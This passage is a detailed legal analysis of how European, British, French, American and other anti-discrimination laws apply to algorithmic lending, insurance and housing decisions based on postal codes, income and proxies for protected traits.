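A claim of indirect discrimination would be easy to make in the top row and hopeless in the bottom row. The middle row, where the lender rejects 25% of minority applicants and 18.4% of the others, is hard to judge because European courts have no fixed threshold for a "particular disadvantage". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that judges decide this case by case, and that much depends on the type of harm and on whether it falls on a minority. American agencies have a rule of thumb for hiring: a group's success rate normally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. In the top row the lender accepts 50% of minority applicants and 89.5% of the others, a ratio of 56%, which is well below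 80%. In the middle row the ratio is 92%, so the lender would pass.

The directive covers any neutral-looking "provision, criterion or practice", so a model that gives everyone in A a low score would count even if the lender has no written policy about A. The claimant also does not have to explain why the minority does worse. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at only about 40% of the rate for white candidates, for reasons nobody could identify. This matters for machine learning because companies often cannot explain why their models treat a group worse.

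The choice of whom to compare can decide the case. The lender refuses everyone in A, so there is no ethnic difference within A, and there is none outside A either. The gap appears only when one compares all 10,000 applicants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a standard measure for European courts, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares the minority's share of the people refused (60% in the top row) with its share of the people accepted (15%), then repeats the comparison within subgroups, such as people on similar incomes.

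Comparing applicants within subgroups makes sense if the trait that defines the subgroups is a good reason for a refusal. But a lender could ask the court to use postal codes as the subgroups, and the ethnic gap would vanish. The lender has to prove that postal code is a good reason when it justifies its rule, so a court should not let it skip that proof by choosing the comparison.

The disadvantaged group must also be one that the directive recognises. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car finance company asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. It also rejected the indirect discrimination claim, because the rule applied to everyone born outside a group of European countries and did not disadvantage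 people of a particular ethnic origin. A claim against a postal code rule that disadvantages immigrants in general, with no single ethnic group clearly worse off, could fail for the same reason.

### Electricity meters in Roma districts

The leading European judgment on a rule about address is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ installed all the meters in one district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, compared with 1.70 metres elsewhere. Most residents of the district were Roma, and the company used the high pylons only in Roma districts. It placed every customer's meter there at this height, regardless of payment history, according to *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*, a case page by the Open Society Justice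 Initiative, which supported the complaint.

Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, thought the company was overcharging her but could not read her meter to check. She could ask for a vehicle with a lifting platform, or pay for a second meter inside the shop.

Nikolova told the Court that she was not Roma. The Court held that the directive protected her anyway, because she suffered the disadvantage together with her Roma neighbours and because of the district's ethnic make-up. The 800 refused applicants from outside the minority in the top row of the table could therefore bring a claim as well. Britain added a similar rule for indirect discrimination to the Equality Act with effect from 2024 (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*). But people outside a protected group can claim in this way only if a protected group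 around them is at a disadvantage, so nobody in the bottom row has a claim.

The case also shows that a claimant does not always need statistics. There were none on how many Roma lived in the district, so the Bulgarian court relied on the area's reputation as the town's largest Roma district and on both sides' agreement about where the company used the pylons.

CHEZ said it had raised the meters to stop tampering and illegal connections. It offered no proof and withdrew its request for an expert report, arguing that the problem was common knowledge. That was risky because, under Article 8 of the Racial Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate.

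The Court of Justice left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, as it always does when interpreting EU law for a national court, but it gave strong hints. If the company had chosen the district because its residents were mostly Roma, this was direct discrimination, and the tampering could not excuse it. If the reasons were not ethnic, the practice was still indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. Preventing tampering was a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court had to consider whether other methods would work. It had already noticed press reports about meters that can be read remotely. The Court of Justice added in its press summary that the practice seemed disproportionate even if the tampering was real (European Court of Justice, 2015).

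That last point helps anyone who challenges a rule based on a district's record, because a high rate of theft in an area does not automatically entitle a company to penalise every resident. A higher insurance premium is harder to challenge than the pylons, though, because it does not publicly mark a whole neighbourhood as thieves for years or keep honest customers from checking their bills, as the pylons did.

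### Who has the figures?

In the lending example, the claimant knows that the lender refused her, but not that it refused 50% of minority applicants and 10.5% of the others. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that this is a bigger problem with algorithms than with people. A prejudiced landlord may say something revealing, or a visitor may notice that all the tenants look alike. With a model there are no such signs, so many people never suspect they have a claim. In Europe the lender may not know the figures either, since data protection law usually stops companies from recording customers' ethnicity.

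The Court of Justice has eased the problem in two employment cases. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned on average 6.85% less than men, under a system of pay supplements that nobody outside management could understand. The Court held that the employer had to prove that its opaque system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whom the employer had hired instead. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a court could treat the employer's refusal to provide any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. A claimant could use both judgments against a company that will not explain its model, but she would still need some initial evidence, such as the average pay gap in *Danfoss*.

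Rules about address are easier to investigate than most, because censuses publish the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods. ProPublica collected the Princeton Review's prices for ZIP codes across the United States, compared them with census data on race and income, and found that Asians were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. In one ZIP code in Flushing, New York, 70.5% of residents were Asian and the company quoted its highest price, even though household income was fairly low. The company replied that it based its prices on its costs and the competition in each market.

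A defendant in court would point out that ProPublica measured who lived in the expensive ZIP codes, and that these may not be the people who wanted to buy the course. Even so, a gap of this size should be enough to make a company explain itself under the European rules.

The Zuiderveen Borgesius training slides apply the EU test to this example. The price rule looks neutral and harms an ethnic group, so the company must justify it. A judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim. Whether the price difference is proportionate depends on things like the product (basic groceries or caviar) and the size of the difference (25% or 1%). The Princeton Review's highest price was 27% above its lowest, and its course matters for getting into university but isn't essential, so the outcome would be uncertain.

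In the United States, Asian customers probably had no claim. No general federal statute bans disparate impact in ordinary sales, and the 1866 statute that forbids racial discrimination in contracts covers only intentional discrimination.

### Is an accurate prediction a good enough reason?

A lender or insurer will usually defend its rule by arguing that the risk is real, and this is often a good defence. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that British law accepts genuine differences between people as a reason for treating them differently, except in cases of direct discrimination. An insurer can't charge women less because they drive more safely, even if they do. In a claim of indirect discrimination, however, accurate figures can help to justify the rule. A court is also likely to take seriously the economic case for pricing insurance by risk.

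But accuracy only establishes that the rule is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim. The rule must also be necessary, and a blunt rule may not be. Suppose that 10% of borrowers in postal code A would default, against 4% elsewhere. The lender is right that A is riskier, but refusing all 2,000 applicants there turns away 1,800 people who would have repaid, to avoid 200 who would not. The lender could instead look at each applicant's own payment record or offer smaller loans. An interest rate that covered only the extra losses in A would also be much easier to defend than a blanket refusal. The deposit rule in the skewed version of the electricity example had the same weakness, since the company ignored customers' own records and demanded twenty times the expected loss.

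A defendant may also have no good evidence for its prediction. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave students more money if they lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to choose whose homes to inspect for fraud. The profile gave a higher risk score to younger students, students on vocational courses and students who lived close to their parents. None of these criteria mentions ethnicity, but in 2023 Dutch journalists reported that almost all the students whom lawyers had defended against DUO's accusations had a migration background.

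The accounting firm PwC investigated for the government, and in March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised for indirect discrimination. The research organisation Algorithm Audit later used national statistics to confirm that students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get high scores and home visits. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria. In November 2024 the government set aside about €61 million to repay fines and grants to more than 10,000 current and former students.

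DUO's criteria had some logic, since it is easier to pretend to have moved out if your official address is near your parents' home, but that doesn't show that students who live near home are more likely to cheat. Students from some communities may stay near their families for reasons unrelated to fraud. French organisations have made a similar complaint about the scoring of benefit recipients. Because the Dutch government conceded the point, the case doesn't settle how a court would apply the test. Under *Jyske Finans*, a judge might have asked whether "a non-European migration background" is an ethnic origin at all.

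### Rules about income

A rule about address may affect all ethnic groups equally, because a town's rich and poor districts can have the same ethnic mix. Poverty, however, is almost never spread evenly across all protected groups. On average, women earn less than men, disabled people less than others, and in many countries ethnic minorities less than the majority. A rule that excludes people on low incomes will therefore nearly always put some protected group at a disadvantage, though the law may not protect that group in the field concerned.

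In July 2020, a judge at York County Court in England ruled that a letting agent had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex and disability by refusing to rent to a disabled single mother because she received housing benefit. The refusal was indirect discrimination because women and disabled people are more likely to rely on the benefit. The ruling does not bind other courts. It also depended on British law, which protects more characteristics in services than the EU directives do. Under the directives, only the sex claim would have been available, because they do not protect disabled people outside work.

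The main obstacle to challenging a rule about income is justification. A landlord or lender can argue that a minimum income bears directly on whether someone can pay, which is a better justification than most companies can give for using postal codes. The York agent's justification was weak because it refused everyone on the benefit without checking whether they could afford the rent.

Many decisions that track income still fall outside discrimination law. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone may correlate with her income but says little about whether she will repay. They conclude that British law would not forbid this, because spending habits, income and poverty are not protected. That is right for direct discrimination, but if Android users were disproportionately from one ethnic group, the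 applicant could bring an indirect discrimination claim, and a lender with a weak reason would struggle to justify the rule. Without such a disparity, a poor applicant rejected for her phone would have no claim, however weak the lender's reason.

### When a proxy is as good as the trait itself

Claimants would much rather prove direct discrimination, because companies can almost never justify it. European courts sometimes find direct discrimination even when the decision-maker used an unprotected trait, if that trait is "inextricably linked" to a protected one. Lawyers call such a criterion inherently discriminatory. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer who turns a woman down because she is pregnant directly discriminates based on sex, although most women are not pregnant at any given time.

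For a rule to be direct discrimination, British courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. Their standard example is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A swimming pool let people in free once they had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The rule did not mention sex, and it made no difference to most men. But the people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay were all men, so the rule was direct discrimination.

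Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to algorithms in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. They argue that a claimant must show that the model contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, with an inextricable link to the protected trait ("proxy capacity"), and that the model's use of it significantly influenced the person's worse result. They infer from the case law that the link must be deterministic and that a strong correlation is not enough. Courts often test for this link by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person "but for" the protected trait. James, for example, would have reached pension age if he had been a woman.

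A model can create such a proxy by combining traits that seem harmless on their own. In an example from the paper, a boys' school starts to admit girls in a particular year. Neither attendance at the school nor age alone reveals a person's sex. But all former pupils above a certain age are male, so a hiring model that rewarded this combination would directly discriminate against women, even if nobody had noticed the pattern.

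Standard statistics can miss a link like this. The paper examined a well-known dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. It measured association on a scale from 0 (knowing one trait tells you nothing about the other) to 1 (the two are interchangeable). A person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 with sex, yet of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband", all but one were men. The overall score was low because other categories, such as "own child", contained many people of both sexes.

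A postal code will rarely meet this standard. In the top row of the table, 40% of the people refused in A are not from the minority, so there is no exact correspondence, and there would be none even at 5%. A court would also not readily accept that an applicant would live elsewhere but for her ethnicity. More precise location data might meet the standard. A model that tracks phones to the nearest metre could use visits to a mosque or a disabled toilet, and Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues mention places of worship and disabled toilets as possible proxies. The source of someone's income can also correspond closely to a protected trait, as a disability benefit does to disability.

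One objection to the theory is that courts do not apply a consistent test. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of religious, political or philosophical belief could be direct discrimination on grounds of religion. Someone wearing a large political badge would also break that rule, so the case would not have met the British test of exact correspondence. The paper acknowledges that no court has explicitly required a deterministic link.

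The "but for" question is also hard to answer. Some philosophers and statisticians object that one cannot change a person's ethnicity and keep the rest of their life the same. Ethnicity shapes where people grow up and what schools they attend, so it is unclear what the imagined comparison would be.

In practice, someone who searches thousands of combinations of traits will also find some that match a protected group by chance. In the census data, all the people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there were only 23 of them.

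A broad theory also has a drawback, because a company that uses an inextricable proxy cannot justify it. That is reasonable for pregnancy, but few people would want the same rule for every trait that correlates with membership in a group.

*CHEZ* offers claimants another way to prove direct discrimination. The Court looked at the company's reason for choosing the district and did not require everyone in it to be Roma. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues do not pursue this approach because judges have developed it by examining human motives, and it is unclear what would count as a model's reason.

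### The American test

A disparate impact claim in the United States has three stages, which the housing department, HUD, wrote into a rule for the Fair Housing Act in 2013. The claimant must prove that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest. If the defendant succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

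In Europe, the company has to show that its rule is necessary, including that milder means would not work. In America, the claimant has to find a milder alternative, which is hard when only the defendant can experiment with the model. American courts also rely more on statistics. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it added that a statistical gap is not enough and that the claimant must identify the policy that caused it.

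In *Louis v. SafeRent*, the claimants challenged an algorithm under these rules. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a poor tenant's rent directly to the landlord. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, and the landlord required 443. She offered references for about 16 years of rent paid on time, but the landlord would not reconsider. According to the lawsuit, the score counted debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher, even though vouchers cover about 73% of the rent on average. The claimants argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who are more likely to use vouchers and to have low credit scores.

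In 2023 a federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed, although SafeRent was not the landlord. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability, and a judge approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated the score. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was unlawful, but the settlement helps voucher holders of every ethnicity.

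### The American retreat

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement as far as the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effects differ by field.

| Field | Federal rules in late 2026 | Can private claimants still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 | Yes |
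| Housing, mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | HUD has proposed to repeal its 2013 test | Yes, under the 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Other credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | The regulator removed disparate impact in July 2026 | Disputed |
| Programmes with federal money (Title VI) | The justice and health departments have removed it, and HUD has proposed to | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

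The biggest change concerns credit. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the "effects test" from its credit regulations, effective 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The test had been in the regulations since 1977. The CFPB argues that the wording of the credit statute, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, does not allow disparate impact claims. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

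Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The change also weakens the credit statute's protection for people who live on public assistance. Under the CFPB's reading, a neutral-looking rule that shuts out most benefit recipients, such as a job requirement, is lawful unless the lender meant to exclude them.

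Opponents have sued twice. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others, including two firms that test lending models for discrimination, sued in Washington in May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the consumer group that represents them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower can still argue that the CFPB is wrong.

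HUD's proposal of January 2026 would delete the 2013 test and leave courts to work out their own. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. It mainly argues that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids only intentional discrimination, so the current rules exceed the law. It also argues that organisations that fear liability for unintended gaps will start to balance their decisions by race, which the Constitution restricts. This second argument is a serious objection to setting different score thresholds for different groups, but it has much less force against a lender that stops using postal codes, because that lender applies the same rule to everyone.

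States can keep their own rules. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). So if the lender in the example offered credit cards and refused everyone in postal code A, its minority applicants would have a good claim in the EU and Britain, a contested one under American federal law, and, in some states, a claim under state law.

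## What changes when a statute names economic status or place of residence?

French law forbids companies from treating people worse because of where they live, so people the lender refused in postal code A could sue without mentioning ethnicity. They could sue even in the version of the example where the ethnic mix is the same everywhere and the EU's equality directives give them no claim. French law also protects economically vulnerable people.

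The EU equality directives do not protect financial status, but some other laws do. Belgium, Spain and Quebec name wealth, socio-economic situation or social condition as protected characteristics, a South African court has recognised poverty as one, and many American states protect tenants who pay with a subsidy. A separate EU rule, due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers discrimination by place of residence in consumer credit. Nearly all of these laws let a company justify treating people differently if it has a good reason, so the main benefit to a claimant is that the company has to give one.

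### Address and economic vulnerability in French law

France's general civil statute on discrimination, *LOI n° 2008-496 du 27 mai 2008* (Assemblée nationale and Sénat, 2008), applies to public bodies and companies and covers work, health care, education, social protection and the supply of goods and services. Parliament added "place of residence" to the statute's list of protected traits in 2014. In 2016 it added a person's "particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation, apparent or known to its author", where "author" means whoever treats the person worse.

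Legislators who wanted to add place of residence as a protected ground were thinking of poor suburbs. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale traced the idea to an advisory council's 2008 opinion on jobs for young people from working-class districts. The amendment's sponsors did not want to endanger policies that favour such districts, and the statute expressly allows measures that promote equality for residents of certain areas.

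The awkward wording of the 2016 ground came out of a long search for a term. *La « particulière vulnérabilité économique »* (Neven, Olm and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternatives that a Senate report rejected. The report called "wealth" a dated concept with no legal force in criminal law. It found "social condition" too broad, and "social origin" seemed to contradict social mobility because it ties people's position to their birth. It also objected that a ban on worse treatment of people on means-tested benefits would reduce them to a supposed status of welfare dependant. The bill used "social precarity", but the Senate's law committee replaced the term because the same list of grounds also defines a criminal offence, and the constitution requires criminal law to be precise.

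This wording protects fewer people than "economic status" would. The word "particular" suggests that having a below-average income is not enough. The vulnerability must also be apparent or known to the person who discriminates. A dentist who turns a patient away after seeing her benefit card meets that condition, but an insurer whose software raises prices for a group that happens to be poor may not know that they are. A court could decide that knowledge does not matter in a claim of indirect discrimination, which never requires intent. But the statute's definition of indirect discrimination refers to the same list of grounds, so an insurer could argue that it does.

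### The burglary premium under French law

The residence ground has no such condition. Because the insurer sets the burglary premium by postal code, the customer can claim direct discrimination without showing that anyone is poor or belongs to a minority.

She can also easily prove the difference by requesting two online quotes with identical details except for the address. As under the Racial Equality Directive, the insurer must then prove that it had objective reasons. An indirect discrimination claim under the EU directives would require some evidence about the ethnic make-up of the districts or of the insurer's customers.

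The insurer would probably first argue that the two homes are not comparable because one district has more burglaries. The United Kingdom won with a similar argument in *Carson*, the Strasbourg case on pensioners living abroad. The argument is weaker here because the French statute has a separate rule on when a company may differentiate by residence, and that rule would rarely matter if any difference in risk made two homes non-comparable.

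Under that rule, a company may differentiate in the supply of goods and services if it has a legitimate aim and its means are necessary and appropriate. The exception applies even to direct discrimination, though not to differences based on origin, surname or ethnicity. If burglars break into 2% of homes a year in the customer's district and 1% elsewhere, and the average claim costs €3,000, the insurer expects to pay out €60 a year per home in her district and €30 elsewhere. It could easily defend a surcharge of about €30. If it charged her €150 more, it would have to explain the other €120. A judge might also ask why the insurer ignored the locks, the alarm and the type of building.

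The statute also preserves differences that laws and regulations already provided for and authorised in November 2016. This helps car insurers, because the standard no-claims clause in the French insurance code lists the area where someone drives or garages a car among the characteristics an insurer may use. Home insurance has no equivalent clause, so a home insurer would have to rely on the general rule.

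A moderate burglary premium would therefore probably be lawful in France, but an inflated or unexplained one would not. The Dutch insurer declined to say why it charged more for an address with a letter in the house number. If it had done the same in a French civil court, it would have risked losing, provided the court treated a house number as part of someone's place of residence.

French criminal law is stricter on paper. According to OPPBTP's *Article 225-2 du Code pénal* (2022), a person who refuses to supply a good or service on a listed ground, or attaches a condition based on one, risks three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. For residence, a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale mentions only one exception, for suppliers in manifest danger, and says it must be read strictly. This exception could protect a courier whose drivers face attacks, but hardly an insurer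 that expects more claims. An insurer that refused to cover a whole district might therefore commit an offence. But prosecutors would have to prove intent without the civil rule on evidence that helps claimants. It is also doubtful that a higher price counts as a "condition".

### Wealth, social condition and poverty elsewhere

Four other laws name or recognise economic status in different words. All of them apply to companies as well as public bodies.

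| Law | Wording | When is a difference lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Act of 10 May 2007 | "Wealth" (*fortune*) and "social origin" | If it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means |
| Spain, Law 15/2022 | "Socio-economic situation", and "any other personal or social condition or circumstance" | If it serves a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means |
| Quebec, Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms | "Social condition" | Specific exceptions; a landlord may check whether a tenant can really pay |
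| South Africa, Equality Act of 2000 | "Socio-economic status", as a ground that the government must consider adding | If the defendant proves that the discrimination is fair |

Belgium's term for economic status is the plainest, and as written it protects rich people as well as poor ones. It matters most in renting. Unia, the Belgian equality body, says a landlord may check whether an applicant can pay the rent but may not reject her because her income comes from benefits.

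Spain's list is semi-closed, so a customer could argue that her address is a "personal or social circumstance" even though the law does not mention residence. Article 23 of the law, on artificial intelligence, creates few firm duties. Public administrations must "favour" mechanisms that make their algorithms take account of bias, transparency and accountability, where this is technically feasible. For companies, the article only promotes ethical and trustworthy AI. Someone challenging a price set by an algorithm would do better to use the general ban on discrimination, which carries fines of up to €500,000 for the most serious breaches.

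Quebec has the most case law on the subject. Neven and colleagues studied 45 foreign decisions on grounds like the French one, and 20 of them came from Quebec's human rights tribunal. Quebec's charter does not define "social condition", so judges developed a test with two elements. The objective element is a person's place in the community, which depends on factors such as occupation, income, education and birth. The subjective element is the value that others attach to people in that place because of stereotypes.

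Neven and colleagues suggest that French courts borrow this test, which would make sense of the word "vulnerability". The test fits pricing software less well. A landlord who rejects welfare recipients as unreliable acts on a stereotype, but an insurer can charge poor people more because its model found a correlation, without having any opinion about them. A claimant could reply that charging someone for the average behaviour of people like her has much the same effect as a stereotype.

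The Quebec charter has a special rule that lets insurers use health, as well as age, sex and civil status if actuarial data support it. The rule does not mention social condition, so the insurer could not use it to justify a distinction on that ground. But the charter doesn't protect residence, so a customer who challenged the burglary premium in Quebec would first have to show that it disadvantages people of low social condition.

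South Africa's Equality Act does not include socio-economic status in its main list of prohibited grounds, but section 34 requires the government to give special consideration to adding it. In the meantime, courts can accept an unlisted ground if discrimination on that ground causes or perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or seriously harms the equal enjoyment of rights. An Equality Court accepted poverty as such a ground in *Social Justice Coalition v Minister of Police* (2018). Community organisations complained that poor, mostly Black areas around Cape Town, such as Khayelitsha, had far fewer police officers per resident than richer areas, despite high levels of violent crime. The police allocated officers using a formula based partly on reported crime, which the claimants argued disadvantaged areas where many people do not report crimes. The court held that the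 allocation unfairly discriminated on the grounds of race and poverty.

Of these cases, this one most resembles a dispute about an AI system, because the claimants challenged the output of a formula and did not need to prove that any official meant to harm them. It is less useful as a precedent on poverty alone, since race and poverty overlapped almost completely. The claimants also gained little at first, and the parties were still litigating the remedy in 2022.

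### Where the income comes from

American law offers much narrower protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate because "all or part of the applicant's income derives from any public assistance program". So a lender may not turn down someone who gets $2,000 a month from a disability benefit if it would lend to someone who earns $2,000, but it may turn down both if each receives only $900. The Act also allows the lender to ask about the amount of an applicant's income and how long it is likely to continue.

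Roughly twenty states and more than a hundred cities and counties have similar laws on "source of income" in housing, and most of these laws cover housing vouchers. Texas, by contrast, stops its cities from protecting most voucher holders. Federal housing law doesn't list source of income, so the tenants in the *SafeRent* case had to argue that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

A landlord can often avoid a source-of-income rule by setting a minimum income. Suppose a flat rents for $2,000 a month, of which a voucher pays $1,460 and the tenant pays $540. If the landlord requires every applicant to earn three times the rent, or $6,000 a month, a tenant who earns $1,800 fails, and the landlord can truthfully say that the voucher was not the reason. California has closed this gap by requiring landlords to apply such a standard only to the tenant's share of the rent. Three times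 $540 is $1,620, so the same tenant passes. A source-of-income law can therefore also restrict minimum-income requirements, but only if legislators write that in.

These rules would not help with the burglary premium. The insurer does not ask where its customers' income comes from, and neither the credit statute nor most source-of-income laws apply to insurers.

### Consumer credit in the European Union

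EU consumer credit law covers more traits than the EU equality directives do. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) requires member states to ensure that the conditions for getting credit do not discriminate against legal residents of the EU "on ground of their nationality or place of residence", or on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter. National laws based on Article 6 apply the Charter's grounds, including "property" and "social origin", to private lenders, whom the Charter itself seldom binds.

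The EU could do this because it adopted *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) as an internal market measure, as the directive's opening lines show. Unlike the equality directives, it did not need the agreement of all governments.

The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including small loans and "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages, which have their own directive. Under its preamble, an insurance contract is not credit merely because the customer pays in monthly instalments, so the directive does not cover the burglary premium.

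Article 6 does not settle whether "place of residence" includes a postal code. The EU used almost the same wording for bank accounts in 2014, in *Chapter IV. Access to Payment Accounts*, and in both texts "place of residence" follows "nationality". That suggests the legislators were thinking of a Portuguese resident who applies to a German bank. But the words are not limited to countries, and a lender that refuses everyone in postal code A treats people worse because of where they live. According to the preamble, lenders need not offer services in areas where they do no business. This protects a regional bank that lends in only one province, but it is a weak defence for a lender that serves a whole city except one district.

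The text refers to the conditions "for being granted a credit", so it clearly covers a refusal. A borrower charged a higher interest rate would find it harder to argue that the text applies, although a high enough rate could make credit practically unavailable.

Lenders may still offer different conditions of access if these are "duly justified by objective criteria". In the earlier example, 10% of borrowers in postal code A default, against 4% elsewhere. The lender would argue that default rates are objective and that this is enough, because Article 6 does not repeat the usual requirement that the means be appropriate and necessary. A borrower would reply that "duly justified" must require more than accurate statistics, since the lender refused 1,800 people who would have repaid. If courts follow the lender, the protection against refusals by postal code will be weak, because most lenders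 that use a postal code will have figures to support it. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the phrase.

In July 2025, one submission from lenders on the German bill asked legislators to word the ban more precisely so that it would not force lenders to enter into contracts.

Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. On 1 October 2026, Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent a formal warning to 16 states that had not notified it of full transposition: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. They had two months to respond before the Commission could take them to court.

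Germany was not on the list. It passed its *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) in May 2026. Austria's new consumer credit act took effect on 20 November, according to APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). France's status is less clear. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026), a trade tracker, in February counted France as having fully transposed the directive, but the Commission still listed its transposition as incomplete in October. Spain's new guarantees for borrowers were not yet in force that month, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

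The delay matters because a directive does not by itself give a borrower rights against a private lender. Until Dutch law contains the rule, a Dutch applicant refused credit because of her postal code cannot rely directly on Article 6. She could ask a judge to read existing Dutch law in line with the directive, or claim damages from the state. The delay affects French and Spanish borrowers less, because their national equality laws already protect residence or socio-economic situation.

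### A duty that binds only public bodies

Great Britain's Equality Act addresses poverty without making it a protected characteristic. Section 1 requires certain public bodies, when making strategic decisions, to have "due regard" to the desirability of reducing inequalities of outcome that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty is to consider the matter, so a council that has done so properly may still choose the option that is worse for poor residents.

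The duty has applied in Scotland since April 2018 and in Wales since March 2021. In England the coalition government decided in 2010 not to bring it into force. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to bring it into force, but it still had no start date when ministers asked for evidence on it in 2025. Some English councils follow it voluntarily.

Section 3 of the Act rules out private claims for a breach, but a person or organisation with a sufficient interest can ask a court to review whether the body considered the matter. If the court finds that it did not, the body will usually have to take the decision again. So a campaign group in Cardiff could challenge a council that bought fraud-detection software without considering its effect on poor residents. The duty does not help a customer there who pays the burglary premium, because her insurer is not a public body.

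The Swiss constitution does ban discrimination based on social status, but the ban is similarly limited. According to Pannatier and Daviet's *How and why algorithms discriminate*, it applies only to the state, and Switzerland has no general law against discrimination by private parties.

### How often people use these grounds

In France, few people file complaints about discrimination based on economic vulnerability or place of residence. The *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) of the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body and ombudsman, counts 6,362 discrimination complaints in 2025, in a country of more than 68 million people. Economic vulnerability accounted for 2% of them (roughly 130) and place of residence for 1% (roughly 60), compared with 27% for disability. Only 17% of the complaints about economic vulnerability, or about 20, concerned private goods and services.

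Neven and colleagues looked for the reasons by surveying people who work in health, housing, migration and food aid. They received 216 responses, though the sample was not meant to be representative. Nobody who gave an interview or answered in their own words used the statutory phrase about economic vulnerability. They spoke of great poverty or great precarity, and several said they found the legal term hard to understand.

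The respondents also said it is hard to prove that poverty was the reason when, for example, a receptionist treats someone badly because of their clothes, teeth or way of speaking. The people affected need money or housing quickly, while a court case takes years. Some fear reprisals from an office they depend on, and others are ashamed to present themselves as poor. Comparison is also difficult. The study quotes the law professor Gwénaële Calvès, who observes that poor people are rarely in a situation "similar" to that of the people with whom a court must compare them.

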